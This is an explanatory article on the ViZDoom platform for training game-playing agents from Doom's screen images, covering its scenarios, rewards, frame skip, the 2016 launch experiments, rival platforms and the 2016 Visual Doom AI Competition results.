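# ViZDoom as a benchmark for AI decision-making in a first-person shooter

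## What ViZDoom is and what it asks of an agent

ViZDoom is a software library for building programs that play the video game Doom from the picture on the screen, and for measuring how well they play. Doom, released in 1993, is a first-person shooter. The player sees the game's world through a character's eyes, walks through rooms and corridors, shoots monsters, and picks up weapons, ammunition, armour and medical kits. A group at Poznan University of Technology in Poland released ViZDoom in 2016. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) presented it in *ViZDoom* as a platform for research on learning from raw visual information.

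Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) pointed out in *ViZDoom Competitions* that computer opponents in shooters usually still "cheat" by reading maps and the positions of objects and players from the game's internal data. A ViZDoom agent, the program that receives observations from the game and chooses the actions, normally has the screen and a few numbers such as its health, while a person has the screen and perhaps the sound.

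The library runs on ZDoom, a modernised open-source version of the Doom engine, and can draw thousands of small frames per second on a single processor core. For licensing reasons, it does not include Doom's artwork. According to the Farama Foundation's *FAQ*, it uses a free replacement, Freedoom, unless the user owns Doom and copies in the original files, so two laboratories can train on the same map with monsters that look different. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, now maintains ViZDoom along with other open-source tools for this kind of research. At the start of August 2026, the newest version in its *Release Notes* (2026) was 1.3.0, released on 11 February 2026.

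### One decision, step by step

Researchers rarely set an agent loose on the whole game. They use scenarios, each of which is a map with its own rules, permitted actions, rewards and ending conditions. In the scenario Defend the Center, the agent stands in the middle of a round room while monsters come at it from the wall, and it has three buttons: turn left, turn right and shoot. A single decision runs like this:

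1. The library gives the agent the current state of the game. The main part is the screen buffer, the image a player would see, as a grid of colour values (320 by 240 pixels by default). Two numbers come with it in this scenario, health and ammunition.
2. The agent chooses a combination of buttons. Three buttons that are each either up or down allow 2³ = 8 combinations, including turning while shooting. Turning left and right at once is among them too, and the agent has to find out that this is useless.
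3. The engine applies the buttons and moves the game forward by one or more tics. A tic is the engine's basic step, 1/35 of a second in real-time play.
4. The library returns a reward, a number for what happened in those tics: +1 if a monster died, −1 if the agent did, otherwise 0.

The cycle then repeats with a new image until the episode (one play-through of the scenario) ends. This loop takes about ten lines in the Farama Foundation's example code. One command fetches the state, the researcher's program picks the buttons, and a second command presses them and returns the reward.

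The Farama Foundation's *Enums*, a reference list of settings, includes both on-off buttons and graded controls, for which the agent supplies a number. For sideways movement, 10 means a slow step to the right and −100 means a fast step to the left. For turning, the number is an angle in degrees. Most standard scenarios use only the on-off buttons.

### Learning from rewards

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In most ViZDoom work, the policy is a neural network that researchers train by reinforcement learning. The agent tries different actions without being told what a monster is or which way to face, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

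The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. In Basic, the simplest scenario, one monster stands against the opposite wall and the agent can step left, step right or shoot. The Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments* lists +106 for killing the monster, −5 for every shot and −1 for every tic alive, which gives

return = 106k − 5s − t

where k is 1 if the monster dies and 0 if it does not, s is the number of shots, and t the number of tics. A kill with the first shot after 20 tics is worth 106 − 5 − 20 = 81. Three shots and 60 tics bring it down to 31, and an agent that never fires ends at −300 when time runs out. Quick, accurate shooting is the best policy under this rule, although the rule mentions neither aiming nor monsters' positions.

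In other scenarios, rewards are less closely tied to actions. In Health Gathering, an acid floor drains the agent's health and medical kits restore it. The agent gets +1 for every tic it stays alive and −100 for dying, but nothing for picking up a kit, so a kit increases the agent's reward only later, by keeping it alive for more tics. The connection is even looser in My Way Home, where the agent gets +1 for finding a vest somewhere in a set of connected rooms and loses 0.0001 per tic. If it doesn't find the vest within 2,100 tics, its return is −0.21 whatever it did, so it learns nothing about where to look.

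Researchers sometimes use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards that guide training but do not count towards the reported score. In an early maze version of Health Gathering, Kempka and colleagues added 100 points for a medical kit and took away 100 for a vial of poison. Deadly Corridor's official rules include a similar reward, based on the change in distance to a vest at the far end, so the agent gets feedback at every step. However, an agent that follows this feedback by running straight ahead is shot dead on the way by monsters on both sides.

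Training algorithms also commonly discount future rewards, multiplying a reward n decisions away by γⁿ, where γ is at most 1. Kempka and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in Basic, so a reward 100 decisions away kept about 37% of its value. In the maze, where the whole task is to stay alive for a long time, they did not discount (γ = 1).

### A partial view

The image always leaves out some of the game state that matters to the agent, a condition called partial observability. *ViZDoom* (2018), a paper on agents with recurrent networks that shares its short title with the launch paper, gives the field of view as 90 to 110 degrees, depending on the screen resolution. At 90 degrees, three quarters of the round room in Defend the Center is out of sight, and a monster can reach the agent from behind without appearing on screen.

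A still image also leaves out motion. In Predict Position, a monster walks back and forth along the far wall, and the agent has a single rocket, which takes time to reach it. To aim at where the monster will be, the agent needs some idea of its speed and direction. The natural way to get one is to compare successive frames.

The agent may need memory, which ViZDoom does not provide. Researchers have to add it by storing and combining several recent frames, or by using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one decision to the next. How much memory is enough depends on the scenario. Kempka and colleagues gave their Basic agent only the latest frame and their maze agent the last four states, which covered about one second of play at the rate that agent made decisions. That is long enough to see which way things are moving, but too short for an agent in My Way Home to remember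 a dead end it left ten seconds ago.

### Control modes and frame skip

ViZDoom has four control modes, which differ in who controls the character and whether the game waits for the agent to decide. In the player modes, the agent controls the character. In the spectator modes, a human does, and the agent receives the images and the human's actions. In synchronous mode, the game waits for the agent's decision, however long it takes. In asynchronous mode, the game runs at an adjustable rate, 35 tics per second by default, so a slow agent misses frames and a fast one has to wait for the next frame.

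The difference between the two modes is large for a slow policy. An agent that needs 0.2 seconds per decision loses nothing in synchronous mode, but in asynchronous mode seven tics pass before it reacts. If it needs two seconds, 70 tics pass, which is long enough for a fireball to cross the room. A synchronous score therefore measures the quality of an agent's decisions without counting the time it takes to make them.

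Reinforcement learning nearly always uses synchronous mode, because training can then run as fast or as slowly as the hardware allows, and because games are repeatable. Wydmuch and colleagues described the synchronous modes as fully deterministic, meaning that the same starting point and the same actions produce the same game. However, in maps with animated textures, the image could differ between otherwise identical runs until version 1.3.0 began resetting those textures at the start of each episode.

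Agents can also learn by imitating human play. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) trained networks to press the same buttons as human players. Three people each played 20 games of Health Gathering Supreme, the maze version of Health Gathering, producing about an hour of play and 62,615 pairs of image and buttons. The recordings captured every second tic, and the trained networks acted at the same rate, 17.5 decisions per second.

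Acting on every second tic is a mild case of frame skip, which means holding one decision for several tics before the agent decides again. The engine does not need to draw the picture during the held tics, which saves time, and the command described in the Farama Foundation's *DoomGame* adds up the rewards from all of them. With a skip of four, an agent makes 8.75 decisions per second, or 525 in a one-minute episode of 2,100 tics. Fewer decisions then separate an action from its consequence, which generally makes learning easier. But control is also coarser, so an agent that must hold "turn left" for half a second will swing past its target.

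Frame skip is easy to misread because sources count it differently. In the launch paper, a skip of 4 means that four frames are skipped after the one on which the agent decides, so each decision lasts five tics. In Farama's current interface, `frame_skip=4` means each decision lasts four tics in total, and `frame_skip=1` means no skipping. The default is 1 in Farama's interface and 4 in EnvPool, a separate library that runs many copies of a game in parallel. The usual frame skip is not available in synchronous games with several agents, because every agent has to act before the server moves on by one tic.

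### Data beyond the picture

Besides the screen buffer, ViZDoom can supply a good deal of data about the game. A human player would have some of this data, but the rest is privileged information.

| Data | Contents | Available to a human player? |
|---|---|---|
| Health, armour, ammunition, selected weapon | Current values as numbers | Yes, on the status bar |
| Sound | Audio from the most recent tics | Yes |
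| Notifications | Text messages from the game | Yes |
| Map, normal mode | Walls and rooms the player has already seen | Yes, though competition rules have excluded it |
| Map, other modes | The whole level, optionally with every object in it | No |
| Depth buffer | Distance to whatever each pixel shows | No, a human has to judge it by eye |
| Labels buffer | Which object each pixel belongs to, with its name and outline box | No |
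| Object and sector lists | Every object in the level, and the level's geometry | No |
| Position, angle and velocity | The player's exact coordinates and movement | No |

The depth, labels and map buffers, sound and notifications are off by default. The `viz_nocheat` setting goes further by filling the depth and labels buffers with noise and withholding the player's exact position, angle and velocity. AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* (2018) similarly filled the depth, map and labels buffers with random noise and ruled out the position variables, to limit agents to ["data normally available to human players"]. Its map rule was stricter than that principle requires, since human players can open a map of the areas they have explored.

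Labels matter most for interpreting a score. Much of the difficulty of playing from pixels is recognising that a small brown smudge is a monster, and the labels buffer identifies monsters for the agent. If researchers use labels only during training, the final policy still plays from the picture, so its score is comparable in that respect with that of an agent that never had them.

### The Gymnasium interface

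ViZDoom can be used directly or through Gymnasium, Farama's common interface for reinforcement learning environments. With Gymnasium, a training program written for another game needs few changes to run on Doom. The program calls `reset` to start an episode and `step` to act, and each step returns the new observation, the reward and two signals for the end of the episode.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Env* calls these signals "terminated", for an ending that belongs to the task, such as death, and "truncated", for an ending from outside it, usually the time limit. The distinction affects learning because many algorithms estimate how much reward is still to come from each situation. That estimate should be zero after death, but zero is misleading when a healthy agent in Health Gathering reaches the time limit, because the agent would have gone on collecting points. Since version 1.3.0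 the interface reports a timeout as truncation by default, and earlier versions treated it as termination.

The same release made other changes that can affect results. It gave the default environments a uniform set of configurations and changed the version in their names from v0 to v1, as in `VizdoomBasic-v1`. It also added variants in which the agent can press several buttons at once. The ordinary variants offer a fixed list of single-button actions, so an agent in Deadly Corridor cannot run and shoot in the same tic unless the researcher picks a multi-button variant or changes the setting.

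### The standard scenarios

The ten scenarios below appear most often in research. Their rules come from Farama's current documentation, with a few details from papers where the documentation gives none. One minute of real-time play is 2,100 tics.

| Scenario | Goal | Actions | Rewards | Episode ends | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Shoot one stationary monster | Move left or right, shoot | +106 for the kill, −5 per shot, −1 per tic | At the kill or after 300 tics | Lining up a target; mainly a check that training works |
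| Defend the Center | Kill monsters that approach from all sides | Turn, shoot; limited ammunition | +1 per kill, −1 for dying | At death or after 2,100 tics | Watching all directions, saving ammunition |
| Defend the Line | Kill monsters along the opposite wall, which come back tougher | Turn, shoot; limited ammunition | +1 per kill, −1 for dying | At death | Choosing which threat to deal with first |
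| Deadly Corridor | Reach a vest past six shooting monsters | Move in four directions, turn, shoot | Change in distance to the vest, −100 for dying | At the vest, at death or after 2,100 tics | Pursuing a goal and surviving |
| My Way Home | Find a vest in a set of rooms | Turn, move forward | +1 for the vest, −0.0001 per tic | At the vest or after 2,100 tics | Exploration and navigation |
| Health Gathering | Stay alive on an acid floor by collecting medical kits | Turn, move forward | +1 per tic alive, −100 for dying | At death or after 2,100 tics | Finding out what prolongs life |
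| Health Gathering Supreme | The same in a maze, with poison to avoid | Turn, move forward | +1 per tic alive, −100 for dying | At death or after 2,100 tics | The same, plus navigation and telling kits from poison |
| Take Cover | Dodge fireballs | Move left or right | +1 per tic alive | At death | Connecting incoming missiles with damage |
| Predict Position | Hit a walking monster | Turn, shoot; one rocket | +1 for the kill, −0.0001 per tic | When the rocket hits something or after 300 tics | Aiming ahead of a moving target |
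| Deathmatch | Kill as many monsters as possible in an arena full of supplies | Full movement, sprint, shoot, change weapons | Points per kill, depending on the monster | At death or after 4,200 tics | Fighting, moving and managing supplies together |

Only half of these scenarios have opponents that attack the agent: Defend the Center, Defend the Line, Deadly Corridor, Take Cover and Deathmatch. In Take Cover, the agent cannot return fire. The monster in Basic neither moves nor attacks, and the one in Predict Position walks but does not attack. My Way Home and the two Health Gathering scenarios have no opponents, so a high score there is evidence of navigation or survival skill, not combat skill.

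Farama gives an exact ammunition count only for Predict Position. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025), which used six of these scenarios and a variant of Basic with a rocket launcher, reports 50 rounds in Basic and 26 in Defend the Center. A tutorial by Kieliger also gives 26 for Defend the Center, and both sources derive a best possible score of 25 from it, counting one kill per bullet minus one point for dying. This assumes that the agent dies before the minute is up. For Defend the Line, the 2025 paper reports unlimited ammunition, while Farama's page lists limited ammunition. Without a limit, there is no fixed maximum score, and the game ends because the monsters grow tougher.

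The documentation also describes Health Gathering Supreme only as a version with a more complex layout, without mentioning its poison bottles. *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments* (2019) does mention them, and reports that in version 1.1.7 they were harder to tell from health kits than in the launch paper's screenshots. A texture change like this alters the difficulty for an agent that plays from pixels.

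"Deathmatch" has two meanings in this literature. Gamers use it for a match in which several players fight one another and come back to life after dying. In ViZDoom's standard scenario of that name, one agent faces a stream of monsters. *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* (2018) describes the scenario's arena as an open area surrounded by four rooms, each holding either medical kits and armour or weapons and ammunition. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent instead fights Doom's built-in bots, and its score, counted in frags, is the number of bots it kills minus the number of times it kills itself. A deathmatch score is hard to interpret without knowing which game the agent played.

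Version 1.3.0 added scenarios in which the agent needs more than the picture. In Basic Audio, the monster is invisible and the agent has to find it by sound. In Basic Notifications, a text message specifies which of three monsters to kill, and the agent loses 44 points for killing the wrong one. The release also made Doom's original levels available as environments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Playing original Doom levels*, the default reward in these levels is 1 for reaching the end and 0 for everything else. This makes the feedback as sparse as in My Way Home, on maps designed for human players.

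## The 2016 launch paper: why Doom, and what the first agents learned

In 2016, researchers who wanted an agent to learn from pixels mostly used simple Atari 2600 games, which the Arcade Learning Environment offers through a common interface. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues had made the games popular for this research. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), they trained networks on seven of the games in 2013 and outplayed an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. A larger study followed in 2015. Kempka and colleagues thought the field needed something harder. The best learning algorithms were already ahead of people on average, although people still led in some Atari games.

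They also objected that Atari worlds are flat and look little like the real one, and that the player watches from outside. In Pong the whole court is on screen at once, while a mobile robot sees only what its camera points at. Shooters offered a first-person view, and researchers had worked with Quake III Arena, Counter-Strike and Unreal Tournament for years, but they had given their agents wall positions, enemy locations and other data that players don't get. According to Kempka and colleagues, no shooter-based environment yet existed for agents that rely on the image alone.

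Later results support the point about mastery. In an updated version of *Unity*, their survey of simulators, Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) report that agents had surpassed human-level play on every game in the Atari set by 2020. The main remaining question was how quickly an agent can learn, since the best algorithm needed far more training time than people did on many of the games.

The case for realism is harder to assess. DeepMind (2016) took it further when it released its own first-person platform that December, conjecturing that intelligence may be fundamentally easier to develop in a 3D world than in one that looks like Pac-Man. Neither platform's launch paper tests whether skills from a 3D game carry over to a robot.

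### Choosing an engine

Writing a new 3D world from scratch seemed wasteful to Kempka and colleagues, so they looked for a game to adapt. They wanted a popular open-source shooter that could run in many copies on one machine, fast enough not to hold up learning. The researcher's program had to be able to stop the game while the agent decided, and to change the resolution. They also asked for multiplayer games, easy tools for making scenarios, and support for several operating systems and programming languages. They compared Doom, which takes up 40 MB, with six alternatives:

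| Game | Main reasons for rejection | Disk space |
|---|---|---|
| Quake III Arena | No scripting; client-server design | 70 MB |
| Doom 3 | Complex code, Windows-only tools, scattered community | 2 GB |
| Half-Life 2 | No direct access to the screen image; client-server design | 4.5 GB |
| Unreal Tournament 2004 | No control over game speed, no direct access to the screen image | 6 GB |
| Unreal Tournament (new version, then unreleased) | High system requirements | Over 10 GB |
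| Cube | No update since August 2005, few users | 35 MB |

A client-server design makes it harder to keep the agent's program and the game synchronized, because they communicate over a network connection.

Kempka and colleagues considered Cube, which had simpler code than Doom and a highly intuitive map editor. They wrote that it would have been a great choice if more people had used it. They estimated popularity by counting Google results, 31.5 million for Doom and 0.1 million for Cube. That is a crude measure, but Doom's popularity had practical value because players had already written the editors that researchers would need, and volunteers were still maintaining the engine.

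The ViZDoom team rejected Quake III reluctantly. The game lacked scripting, but DeepMind added a scripting layer when it built its own platform, DeepMind Lab, on it. The DeepMind Lab paper has 21 authors and the ViZDoom paper has five, so the decision probably depended partly on how much engineering a small university group could take on.

### Why speed mattered

Doom's most unusual feature as a testbed for agents is its software renderer. It computes each image on the main processor and leaves it in ordinary memory, where the agent's program can read it directly. Most later games render images on a graphics card, so a program has to copy each one back to main memory. ViZDoom can run on a server with no graphics card or desktop display. Wydmuch and colleagues report that each running copy uses about a dozen megabytes of memory.

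Kempka and colleagues ran ViZDoom on one core of a desktop processor and measured nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second, about 200 times the speed of normal play. Resolution affects the frame rate more than anything else. Wydmuch and colleagues reported 7,000 frames per second at 160 by 120 pixels and 2,500 at 320 by 240.

Such speeds are useful because reinforcement learning requires many samples. Juliani and colleagues note that current algorithms often need up to billions. A billion frames would take 331 days at Doom's normal 35 frames per second, but about 40 hours at 7,000.

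The 40 hours assume that the learning algorithm keeps up with the engine, but in the launch paper it was much slower. The paper's first experiment ran 600,000 learning steps in about an hour and a half, or roughly 110 per second, because adjusting the neural network took far longer than drawing the frames. As intended, the engine was not the bottleneck, but most of its speed went unused. Later training software used more of it. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of safety tests built on ViZDoom, reports up to 50,000 environment steps per second on standard hardware with the training system Sample Factory.

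### DeepMind Lab and Project Malmo

Two similar platforms appeared within nine months of ViZDoom's release. DeepMind Lab was one. The other was Microsoft's Project Malmo, for which Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, chose the building game Minecraft because they wanted flexible agents that learn many different tasks. Wydmuch and colleagues compared the three in 2018:

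| | ViZDoom | DeepMind Lab | Project Malmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | March 2016 | December 2016 | May 2016 |
| Base game | Doom | Quake III Arena | Minecraft |
| Frames per second at 320 × 240 | 2,500 (processor) | 100 (processor), 800 (graphics card) | 120 (graphics card) |
| Object labels and top-down map | Yes | No | No |
| Making scenarios | Visual editors, scripts | Text and visual editor, scripts | XML files, control from the researcher's program |
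| System requirements | Low | Medium | Medium |

The comparison comes from ViZDoom's developers, but their figures for DeepMind Lab are close to those its makers published. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 and 82 frames per second in two levels at this resolution on a processor alone, and 950 and 796 with a graphics card. By those numbers, ViZDoom was 30 to 90 times faster on a processor alone, but only about three times faster than DeepMind Lab with a graphics card. The machines differed, so the ratios are rough. The difference mattered much less to a group with plenty of graphics cards than to one with a few ordinary computers.

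Beattie and colleagues claimed that DeepMind Lab had considerably richer visuals and more naturalistic physics than ViZDoom or Minecraft. Wydmuch and colleagues conceded that ViZDoom's graphics were the simplest of any major first-person environment.

Doom's world is also strictly pseudo-3D, or "2.5D", as Kempka and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. A classic Doom map is a floor plan in which every area has one floor height and one ceiling height, so there can be stairs and ledges but no room above another room. The monsters are flat pictures that always face the player. Wall textures are coarse even when the screen resolution is high, and the physics is simple. An agent can therefore learn to judge distance and find its way, but it will not learn much about how solid objects behave when pushed or dropped.

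The engine also makes some experiments harder to set up. For example, Wydmuch and colleagues say that scenarios with a lot of randomised level geometry take more work in ViZDoom than in DeepMind Lab or Malmo. Other developers have since written maze generators, such as NavDoom and MazeExplorer, to make this easier.

Juliani and colleagues see these as differences of degree. They criticise DeepMind Lab for decades-old rendering technology and Malmo for blocky visuals and rudimentary physics, and they class all three platforms as useful for many tasks of one kind but too narrow for general use. They recommend a modern game engine such as Unity, which their employer sells.

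### Who took it up

More than 666 articles cite ViZDoom, according to its original website. A set of UT Austin course slides gives a figure of over 100 papers that used the platform, which may be more telling because a citation can be a passing mention. The launch paper won the best paper award at its conference, according to ViZDoom's code repository, and the 2018 competition paper received a journal's outstanding paper award in 2022.

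Custom scenarios seem to have mattered at least as much as speed. Farama Foundation's *Third-party environments* lists three test suites that outside researchers built on ViZDoom: LevDoom for altered levels, COOM for learning tasks one after another, and HASARD for safety. Tomilin and colleagues chose ViZDoom for reasons similar to those in the 2016 paper. They wanted first-person vision in a 3D world without the computation a physics simulator requires, and accepted poor visual fidelity and inaccurate physics in exchange.

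ViZDoom has also been maintained for longer than its early rivals. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source code, listed the last change to DeepMind Lab's repository as January 2023. In June 2026, Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* listed Malmo's latest change as October 2023. ViZDoom had a major release in February 2026.

Researchers still use even ViZDoom's simplest scenario, Basic. *Reusing Multimodal Agents* (2026), a study of sound design in games, uses it as a test case, and *Player-1* (2026) tests a general game-playing agent on ten maps, including Basic. *DSLE* (2026), which introduces a learning environment for boss fights in Dark Souls, includes ViZDoom with the Atari, StarCraft II and NetHack environments in its account of the field.

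### Deep Q-learning in the Basic room

To show that agents could learn in ViZDoom, Kempka and colleagues began with Basic, in which the agent sidesteps until it faces a stationary monster and shoots it. They used deep Q-learning, the method from the Atari work. The network estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. Once the estimates are good, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest one. The standard update rule is

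Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward for the decision, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over every action a′ the agent could take there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a slightly better-informed estimate than the old one because it includes a reward the agent has actually received. The learning rate α (0.01 here) sets how far the estimate moves towards it, and γ is the discount factor (0.99). If the decision ends the episode, the target is just r.

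Suppose each decision lasts five tics. A shot that kills the monster earns about 100 points and ends the episode, so Q for shooting when lined up moves towards 100. One sidestep away, the agent loses 5 points over the five tics it takes to line up, so the target for that sidestep is −5 + 0.99 × 100 = 94. Two sidesteps away, the target is −5 + 0.99 × 94 ≈ 88. Repeated updates spread the value of the kill backwards in this way until, anywhere in the room, moving towards the monster has a higher Q than moving away.

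There are too many possible images to store a value for each, so the network computes the values from the image. Training adjusts its weights w to reduce the squared error (target − Q(s, a; w))². The input was one colour frame of 60 by 45 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns anywhere in the image, fed a layer of 800 units. Eight outputs then gave one Q value for each combination of the three buttons.

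The agent also has to try actions that look bad at first. For the first 100,000 learning steps, it chose every action at random. Over the next 100,000, the share of random choices fell steadily to 10%, where it stayed. The agent kept its latest 10,000 experiences in memory and trained on random batches of 40. This technique, called experience replay, helps because successive frames are so alike that training on them in order teaches the network little. Mnih and colleagues had also computed their targets with a temporarily frozen copy of the network, so that the targets didn't shift at every update. Kempka and colleagues didn't use a frozen copy, and their agent still learned the Basic scenario.

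### The best frame skip

The Basic experiment had a second purpose, which was to find out how often an agent should decide. Kempka and colleagues trained agents with 15 different frame skips for 600,000 learning steps each, and then tested every one on 10,000 episodes. They also tested the agents at skips other than the one used in training. Scores are averages with standard deviations:

| Skip in training | Score at the same skip | Score at skip 0 | Training episodes |
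|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 ± 74.9 | 51.5 ± 74.9 | 6,961 |
| 1 | 69.0 ± 34.2 | 69.2 ± 26.9 | 29,378 |
| 4 | 82.2 ± 9.4 | 81.3 ± 11.0 | 104,796 |
| 10 | 80.1 ± 10.5 | 75.0 ± 17.6 | 171,070 |
| 20 | 74.2 ± 15.0 | 73.3 ± 14.0 | 240,956 |
| 40 | 56.2 ± 39.7 | 68.4 ± 19.0 | 308,602 |

No episode can score above 101, so a standard deviation of 74.9 means that the agent without frame skip sometimes failed badly. Kempka and colleagues noticed that agents with low frame skips were more likely to stand idle or walk away from the monster.

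One reason is that, with the same number of decisions, the agent at skip 4 completed 15 times as many episodes as the one at skip 0, so it had far more chances to see a kill. Frame skip also reduces the number of decisions through which the value of a kill has to pass back. If the monster is 20 tics of sidestepping away, that number is 20 without frame skip but only four at skip 4, where each decision lasts five tics. An agent that picks a new random action every tic also explores poorly, because it mostly jitters on the spot.

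At the other end of the table, control is too coarse: with a skip of 40, a single sidestep lasts 1.2 seconds.

Tests at skip 0, where the agent decides at every tic, help separate frame skip's effect on learning from its effect on control. The agent trained at skip 4 still scored 81.3 in this test, almost 30 points more than the agent trained at skip 0. Frame skip therefore helped mainly with learning and was hardly needed for playing well afterwards. The agent trained at skip 40 improved from 56.2 to 68.4 when tested at skip 0, so coarse control explains part of its low score. It was still about 13 points behind the agent trained at skip 4, presumably because it had also learned less well.

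The general shape of the results deserves more weight than the exact peak at a skip of 4. Agents with skips of 5, 6 and 7 scored between 81.2 and 81.8, and since each setting appears to have had only one trained agent, luck in training could account for gaps that small. Kempka and colleagues recommended a range of 4 to 10. They gave every agent the same number of decisions, so the agent without frame skip saw much less of the game and might have caught up with longer training. Each agent took 91 to 99 minutes to train, so the comparison is fair for anyone limited by computing time. Kempka and colleagues also suggested starting with a high skip and lowering it during training, but didn't try it.

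### The medikit maze

Kempka and colleagues described the Basic scenario as closer to a 2D arcade game than to a true 3D world. Their second experiment used the harder maze version of Health Gathering, where an agent that survives the full minute scores 2,100 and one that stands still scores 284.

The network was larger, with three convolutional layers and 16 outputs for the combinations of four movement buttons. It received the last four states, each combining an image of 120 by 45 pixels with the agent's health and the number of tics since the start. With a frame skip of 10, the agent made about three decisions per second.

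The agent probably learned much of its behavior from the shaping rewards for medical kits and poison vials, since picking up a kit earned as much reward in training as surviving for 100 tics. Kempka and colleagues reported no run without these shaping rewards, so it is unclear how much the agent would have learned from the survival reward alone.

Training took 29 hours, including regular tests, for a million learning steps. The agent occasionally reached a perfect score fairly early, but its average rose slowly to about 1,300 at the end, a little over halfway between the score for standing idle and the maximum. Scores still varied widely at that point, and from some starting positions the agent apparently survived no longer than a random player. The average was still rising when training ended, so more training might have helped. The score also dropped suddenly and briefly three times during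 training, for unexplained reasons.

Kempka and colleagues saw the agent head for medical kits, steer around poison rather clumsily, and back out of dead ends. But it often stopped and turned alternately left and right, as if unable to choose a direction, and lost health while it did so. They thought this was the most likely direct cause of the disappointing average. A plausible explanation is that two directions had almost equal Q values, so a slight turn changed the image enough to give the other direction the higher value. The agent had only about one second of memory, so little kept it to an earlier choice.

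Two working examples are good evidence that an agent can learn from images in a first-person 3D world, which is the claim Kempka and colleagues set out to support. The examples are much weaker evidence about how hard Doom is. The authors wrote the scenarios and chose the rewards, and they presented the freedom to match a scenario's difficulty to the learning algorithm as one of the platform's strengths. They tried only one algorithm, so the scores can't show whether ViZDoom separates good methods from bad ones. They also gave no human score, although they remarked that the maze takes a lot of focus even for a person, and they based their description of the agents as "human-like" on watching them play.

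Neither scenario had an enemy that attacked the agent. Agents were also tested in the same surroundings they had trained in, with only the positions of the agent, the monster or the items changing, so an agent could do well without being able to handle a new map.

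## The Visual Doom AI Competitions of 2016 and 2017

ViZDoom's developers ran an open contest, the Visual Doom AI Competition, at the IEEE Conference on Computational Intelligence and Games in 2016 and 2017. Teams submitted agents, and the organisers had them shoot one another on a shared map, which was a harder test than the two scenarios in the launch paper.

### How the matches worked

Wydmuch and colleagues let teams prepare their agents with any training method, extra maps, practice against the built-in bots, and privileged information such as the depth buffer. During matches, an agent had only the screen image and the numbers on the status bar. Teams chose the resolution and colours, and whether their agent saw Doom's original artwork or the free substitutes.

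The matches were asynchronous, so the game did not wait for slow agents. Each agent had its own computer with an Intel i7 processor and a mid-range graphics card (a GTX 960 with 4 GB of memory). Teams could use as much computing power as they wanted for training, but the finished policy had to run in real time on the same hardware as everyone else's.

The score was the number of frags, meaning kills minus suicides. Suicides are common in Doom because an exploding rocket also hurts the player who fired it. Agents lost no points when an opponent killed them. In 2016, an agent that died respawned immediately, as far as possible from the other players, and was invulnerable for the first two seconds.

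The competition had two tracks:

- **Track 1, limited deathmatch.** The agents fought on one map that the teams knew in advance, and the rocket launcher was the only weapon. The map was mostly narrow spaces, where a rocket that hits a nearby wall can kill an opponent, or the agent that fired it.
- **Track 2, full deathmatch.** The agents fought on three maps they had never seen. They started with a pistol and could pick up better weapons. The maps were larger and more open, so accurate aim mattered more.

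Wydmuch and colleagues considered Track 2 much harder than Track 1, where an agent could do fairly well by moving at random and aiming accurately. On Track 2, it also had to decide where to go, which weapon to use, and when to explore or wait.

Each track in 2016 consisted of 12 ten-minute matches. ViZDoom at the time supported only eight players and Track 1 had nine, so each agent sat out one of the first nine matches, and the two weakest also missed the last three.

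### The 2016 results

| Agent | Entered by | Track 1 frags | Track 1 deaths (of which suicides) | Track 2 frags | Track 2 deaths (of which suicides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Facebook AI Research | 559 | 413 (38) | – | – |
| Arnold | Carnegie Mellon students | 413 | 217 (119) | 164 | 5 (3) |
| Clyde | University of Essex | 393 | 509 (83) | – | – |
| TUHO | University of Eastern Finland | 312 | 465 (112) | 51 | 77 (22) |
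| 5vision | Independent team | 142 | 497 (64) | 12 | 131 (14) |
| ColbyMules | Colby College | 131 | 516 (91) | 18 | 129 (8) |
| AbyssII | Individual | 118 | 542 (99) | – | – |
| WallDestroyerXxx | Individual | −130 | 315 (143) | −9 | 156 (11) |
| Ivomi | Individual | −578 | 838 (727) | −2 | 137 (15) |
| IntelAct | Intel Labs | – | – | 256 | 83 (41) |

F1 won Track 1 easily. In the match scores that Poznan University of Technology published, another agent outscored it only once, when Arnold won the sixth match by 45 frags to 43. Ivomi finished last and killed itself 727 times in eight matches, about once every seven seconds.

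Clyde came third even though its training was incomplete. In Engadget's *Facebook and Intel reign supreme in 'Doom' AI deathmatch* (2016), its developer, Dino Ratcliffe, blamed the incomplete training for Clyde's occasional suicides. He had also seen the fully trained version, which he did not submit, fire more in corridors near the points where dead players return, a tactic that human players call spawn camping and look down on. The competition version did this too, but less noticeably.

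On Track 2, IntelAct had the most kills on all three maps, but it killed itself 17 times on the second, where Arnold beat it by 36 frags to 32. Fights were much rarer than on Track 1, with 604 total kills in two hours compared with 2,836. Four of the seven agents finished with 18 frags or fewer. Wydmuch and colleagues saw agents circle the same spot and wait for targets to appear. They judged the agents decent at aiming and shooting but poor at exploring, escaping and defending themselves.

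### Arnold's crouch

Arnold died only five times in two hours of play on Track 2, and three of those deaths were suicides. Opponents killed it twice, compared with 42 times for IntelAct and 121 times for ColbyMules.

Arnold avoided fire because its developers had programmed it to crouch all the time, not because it had learned to. Many shots missed it because none of the agents could aim up or down, and the other agents had probably never seen a crouching player in training. Crouching also helped on Track 1, where opponents killed Arnold 98 times and F1 375 times.

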